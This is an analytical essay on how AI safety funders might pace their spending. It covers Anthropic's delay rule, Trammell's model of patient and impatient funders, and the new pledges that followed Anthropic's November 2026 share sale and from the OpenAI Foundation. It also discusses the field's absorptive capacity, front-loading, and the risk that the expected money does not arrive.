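Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the delay under Anthropic's rule hopelessly short. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. If dangerous self-improvement is six model generations away, as he supposes it might be, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days in total and the proposed law 12 to 18 months. Even the longer delay would be too short for most institutions or laws to catch up, though it could be enough for safeguards like those Anthropic finished in seven and a half months.

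Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check such measures. Anthropic will still use new models for safety and security work during the 14 days, and it decides what counts as such work. Outsiders also can't check how long it postponed new training, because they never saw the original date. The delay was probably real, since Anthropic had reported a delay of over a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But competitors who can't see a delay have little reason to slow down in return.

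### The case against slowing down

A slower pace postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Anyone who shares that belief should count each year of delay as a very large loss, as Bostrom does in his model.

Coordination could also help companies more than the public. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form an anti-competitive "moat". Agreements between companies to hold back products can also resemble a cartel. These risks are a good reason for governments to set the terms of coordination, but they do little to show that the current pace is safe.

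The most influential objection to slowing down, both in Washington and at AI companies, is that rivals would not slow down too, especially those in China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper rejects this view, arguing that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and encourages the other side to race, and that the prize for winning may be smaller than people think. If the added danger is large enough, racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself.

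How much a slowdown would harm the United States depends on the size of its lead over China. Amodei wants to protect that lead with export controls while American companies take more care. Mowshowitz supports this and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave more room for caution.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Fear that authoritarian states will build transformative AI first is a reason not to pause alone, but it would no longer apply if they paused too. Amodei's other objections, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply. The second depends on evidence that Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has not provided.

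## How should a funder allocate when other funders move at another pace?

The earlier spending model assumes that a single funder controls all the money for AI risk. In practice there are several funders, and all of them benefit from a safety result that any one of them pays for. How fast each should spend therefore depends on what the others will do.

### Patient and impatient funders

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders of the same public good. Each has a fixed budget and can invest whatever it hasn't yet spent. They differ only in their discount rates, so the impatient funder cares less about benefits that come later.

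The model is about philanthropy in general, but it also fits funders who disagree about AI timelines. If money becomes worthless when transformative AI arrives, a constant hazard rate of arrival works exactly like a discount rate. A funder who expects early arrival then behaves like the model's impatient funder, even if it cares about the future as much as a funder who expects late arrival.

Trammell's main result is that the less patient of two funders pays for everything until its money runs out, while the other saves and takes over afterward. This happens even if one funder is only slightly more patient, because each dollar the impatient funder spends early is a dollar the patient one can keep for later.

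If each doubling of a year's spending is worth the same, the handover comes after T years:

T = (1/i)·ln[1 + (B_i·i)/(B_p·p)·e^(p/i − 1)]

Here i and p are the impatient and patient funders' rates, and B_i and B_p are their budgets. With rates of 10% and 3% and equal budgets, the impatient funder runs out of money after 9.8 years. It starts by spending 16% of its budget a year, compared with 10% if it were alone. If its budget were a tenth of the patient funder's, it would run out in about 18 months.

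The impatient funder can spend quickly because it knows the patient funder will take over. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. The patient funder would like to threaten to stay away, but once the impatient funder's money is gone, staying away would hurt the patient funder's own cause.

Both funders lose by failing to coordinate. In the example with equal budgets, total spending halves on the day the patient funder takes over from the impatient one, and both would prefer to move some money from just before that day to just after it. But if the impatient funder saved a little more, the patient one would respond by starting later.

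A simple agreement would fix most of this. Each funder would start now and spend as it would if it were alone, with the impatient one paying out 10% of its remaining money a year and the patient one 3%. By a numerical calculation from Trammell's formulas, the impatient funder's gain is equivalent to a 6% increase in both budgets, and the patient funder's to a 2% increase. Trammell proves that funders can sustain any arrangement both prefer to the selfish plan, as long as each can see what the other spends and would return to that plan if the other broke the deal.

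If the impatient funder doubts that the patient funder's money will ever appear, it spends 10% a year as though it were alone, and the patient funder waits about 8.5 years before it starts spending. So the more confident a funder is that others will give later, the more reason it has to spend quickly now. Much of the current argument among AI safety donors is about how much confidence is justified.

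The model assumes that a grant this year does not make next year's grants more useful. This omission matters for AI preparation because early grants in a young field train people and build organisations that later grants depend on. The model also assumes that the patient funder can spend any amount well from the day it starts.

### When one grant displaces another

Suppose donors give a field $10 million a year, and a large funder will arrive in two years and raise the total to $100 million a year. A small funder has $2 million and knows all this. The table shows what its money achieves if each doubling of a year's funding counts as 1 unit of value.

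| When the small funder gives | Benefit |
|---|---|
| Half this year and half next year | 0.275 |
| All this year | 0.263 |
| All in the third year, after growing 10% a year | 0.035 |

Giving before the large funder arrives does about eight times as much good as giving afterwards. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the $2 million grew to about $21 million in two years.

The best allocation changes little if the large funder might not come. Keeping a third of the money for the third year would help slightly if the large funder never came, but would do much more harm if it did. It makes sense only if the chance of the large funder coming is below about 5%.

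Once the large funder is making grants, a small grant may also displace one of them. If the small funder gives $1 million to a team that the large one would have supported anyway, the large funder has $1 million more for its next project. Suppose there is an 80% chance of this, and that the next project does a fifth as much good per dollar. The small grant then does, on average, 36% as much good as it appears to. If the next project is in global health, most of the money in effect goes there instead of to AI safety.

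The same reasoning limits how much credit a small funder can take for starting an organisation. Suppose a $1 million founding grant creates an organisation that later attracts $10 million from the large funder. If that $10 million would otherwise have gone to work that was nearly as good, the founding grant has added little beyond its own $1 million. But if the money would have stayed in an investment account because nothing worth funding existed, the founding grant has put all $10 million to use.

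### The money now arriving

Anthropic went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The sale made several very large charitable pledges easier to value. The other big source of funding is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

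| Source | Size | What exists so far | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, about $74 billion | Shares in a company that Anthropic owns | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees | About $23 billion, plus $53 billion in matching shares | Pledges | Spring 2027 for many of them |
| Anthropic's seven founders | About $112 billion | Revocable pledges | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
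| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | A commitment with no time frame | $1 billion promised for the year to March 2027 |

The table uses a share price of $83 (the offer price) for the founders' pledge, $87.64 (the closing price on 23 November) for the fund, and about $95 for the employees' shares.

Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity, but the company's filing with the US securities regulator describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients. They also face the longest lock-up, a period after a share sale when insiders may not sell, at up to 365 days compared with up to 180 for most other holders.

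About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. The board may also add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) had earlier described the condition for these additions as unspecified revenue targets.

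Few of these shares have become grants. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits through a donor-advised fund, an account where money counts as donated for tax purposes before the donor chooses the charities. The first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other local causes. Fortune (2026) reports that US donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out around a quarter of it each year. The law sets no minimum payout, so an employee's shares could stay in one for decades.

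The OpenAI Foundation made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). Granting $1 billion in a year would be more than 130 times as much. In March, the foundation was still looking for an executive director to oversee the work.

Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is for health research and work on AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. The foundation has also put an OpenAI co-founder in charge of "AI resilience", which may overlap with safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. Its commitment closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards,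 but this is political spending, which Canelakes counts separately from charity. Global health and animal welfare groups are also courting Anthropic's employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

### How much the field can use

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend well in a year, given its people and organisations. Absorptive capacity became a common worry among donors in May 2026, when Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated the new philanthropic assets at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $370 billion. She thought donors might want to spend 10% of that, or $37 billion, a year (Ransohoff, 2026, *The third wave of American philanthropy*).

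That rate would be unusually high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich points out that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5% a year. At 1.2%, giving from the same assets would come to $4.4 billion. The comparison is loose, since Ransohoff counts only money that its owners already intend to give. Berger calls 10% "not a crazy assumption" because he thinks these donors may spend faster than earlier ones. But he considers the range of outcomes much wider than any single figure suggests. Reich adds that donors who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years have a stronger case for spending quickly, because fewer causes may need their money afterwards.

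PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates how much philanthropic money could reach AI safety. This is one person's scenario, published in July before the share sale, and he says it isn't a forecast. In his base case, the money available to the field jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about level. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly in 2028. Its capacity catches up in 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere.

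His figures imply that capacity grows by about 49% a year. If it grew by 25%, the top of the range that MacAskill and Taylor report for the effective altruism community, it would not catch up with the money until 2037. Ord's forecast gives about a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2033, and the AI Futures Project would expect it years earlier. If the field only learns to use the money in the 2030s, that may therefore be too late.

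However, the capacity estimate may be too low. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 already exceed the scenario's limit for the whole field in 2028. This is partly because the scenario counts only "strict" AI safety and partly because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving may also be committing money faster than its grantees can use it well, but nobody will know for some time.

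The scenario assumed that the founders' pledges were worth $78.3 billion. At the offer price in the share sale, they are worth 43% more, which increases the money available but not the number of trained researchers.

*The Absorption Problem*, an essay by the chief executive of the charity GiveDirectly, explains why organisations struggle to grow fast. In 2020 GiveDirectly went from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million. The money reached hundreds of thousands of families, but many staff burned out and the charity took risks that the chief executive says he wouldn't take again. New employees need help from experienced staff, so rapid hiring lowers an organisation's capacity before raising it.

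His examples come mostly from global poverty, and a research institute doesn't need cold chains or village enrolment. But he thinks advocacy is also limited by talent and the number of winnable campaigns. He has often seen heavy political spending provoke organised opposition, and Berger's experience with the California AI bill fits that pattern.

Funders need staff too. Coefficient Giving has about 180 people to distribute roughly $1 billion a year, and the Gates Foundation has one or two thousand for about $9 billion. At those ratios, distributing $6.84 billion a year would take roughly 800 to 1,500 people. Few people have experience judging AI safety grants, so most of them would have to learn on the job.

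### The case for front-loading

Front-loading means spending a larger share of a budget now than an even schedule would. Its simplest justification, shown in the worked example above, is that a dollar achieves more when few others are being spent. Berger also advises donors who have cash today to front-load. He recommends that they fill the best funding gaps now, because fewer may be left later, and build the infrastructure that new donors will need.

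Early donors can also influence what later ones fund. A new foundation with billions to spend and few staff will begin by choosing from organisations that already exist. Large funders can easily support a proven group, but they are often too slow or too cautious to be its first donor. Someone who funds an unusual project in 2026 may give it the track record it needs for a large funder to consider it in 2028.

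Organisations that inspect AI developers also have reason to prefer donors with no ties to those companies, because they lose credibility if they depend on the developers' founders or foundations. More money from Anthropic and OpenAI makes independent funding scarcer relative to these organisations' work, so small donors will keep their advantage there after the large sums arrive.

The lock-ups will keep most of Anthropic's employee shares out of use until the spring, and the founders' shares for longer. A donor who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 can't wait for that money.

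Donors can sometimes avoid this problem by trading across time. An Anthropic employee whose shares are locked up could promise to give to a friend's preferred global health charity in 2028 if the friend gives the same amount to AI safety now. Trammell's two funders fail to strike this kind of bargain, which gets money to both causes when they most need it. The friend bears the risk that the shares fall or the employee's priorities change.

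### If the money doesn't come

AI safety organisations have relied on a windfall before. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away most of his fortune. Many people in effective altruism were counting on that money. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The staff of his philanthropic fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

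Fraud on that scale is rare, and the Public Benefit Fund already holds real shares in a listed company, but young companies can lose most of their value without fraud. Anthropic's shares moved by more than $30 within three days of trading. Between 19 and 23 November, the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion, a loss about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

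Diversifying is difficult because both sources in PierreChuzeville's scenario depend on the value of leading AI companies, so bad news for one would probably hurt the other. Even Coefficient Giving is not fully separate, because its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. However, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year, according to AsiaOne.

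How much a crash in AI shares would matter depends on its cause. If they fell because progress had slowed, transformative AI would probably be further away, and the field would have longer to recover. If they fell after a serious accident, or because a government had restricted the developers, demand for safety work would rise just as funding fell. Suppose a field gets 60% of its budget from AI shares and they lose 70% of their value. Its income would fall by 42%, and without reserves it would have to lay off about two in five people.

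The earlier example showed that doubt about future money is rarely a reason to leave cash idle, but it is a much better reason to avoid commitments that depend on that money. Suppose a small funder has $2 million and each team costs $500,000 a year. The funder can start one team and guarantee it four years of funding, or start two and guarantee each two years. If a team that closes after two years achieves nothing lasting, starting two is better only if the chance that a large funder takes over their funding exceeds 50%. If a team that closes early still does a quarter of the good it would have done in four years, the threshold falls to a third.

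Hurrying also risks funding weak projects. A funder that sets a spending target will lower its standards when good applications run out. In a field short of experienced people, a grant to a poor project can do more harm than good, because the project can hire researchers away from a better one. The case for front-loading is therefore strongest for donors who know of specific neglected projects, and much weaker for those who would only add to a general fund that already struggles to find good projects.

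### Spending that is useful either way

Training grantmakers is useful whether or not tens of billions in new funding arrive. If the money comes, the field will need several times as many people who can tell a good proposal from a weak one. Better judgment matters even more if it never comes, because each remaining grant is more important. Coefficient Giving is already short of staff time, so the new people would be useful immediately. A funder could start by giving promising people small budgets and reviewing the results after a year.

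Founding organisations is nearly as safe a choice, provided they start small. A team of five with two years of guaranteed funding can do useful work whatever happens to Anthropic's share price, and could grow quickly if a larger funder appeared. Hiring fifty people in expectation of that funder would leave the organisation unable to survive without it. Funding managers, accounting and hiring systems is also a good bet, since the GiveDirectly essay suggests that these fail first when an organisation grows fast.

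A large expansion of a well-known organisation is harder to justify just before the new donors are expected to arrive. They are likely to fund it anyway, so the early grant would mostly save them money. If they don't come, the organisation may have to dismiss the people it has just hired.

The new funders can make everyone else's decisions easier without giving up much. Anthropic has said it will disclose more in the coming months about how its fund will work. If it published a list of what the fund will and won't support, smaller donors could see where their grants are likely to be displaced. If the new funders made multi-year promises in dollars instead of shares, organisations could hire before the lock-ups end. A grantee without such a promise is safer keeping at least a year's costs in cash than in AI shares.
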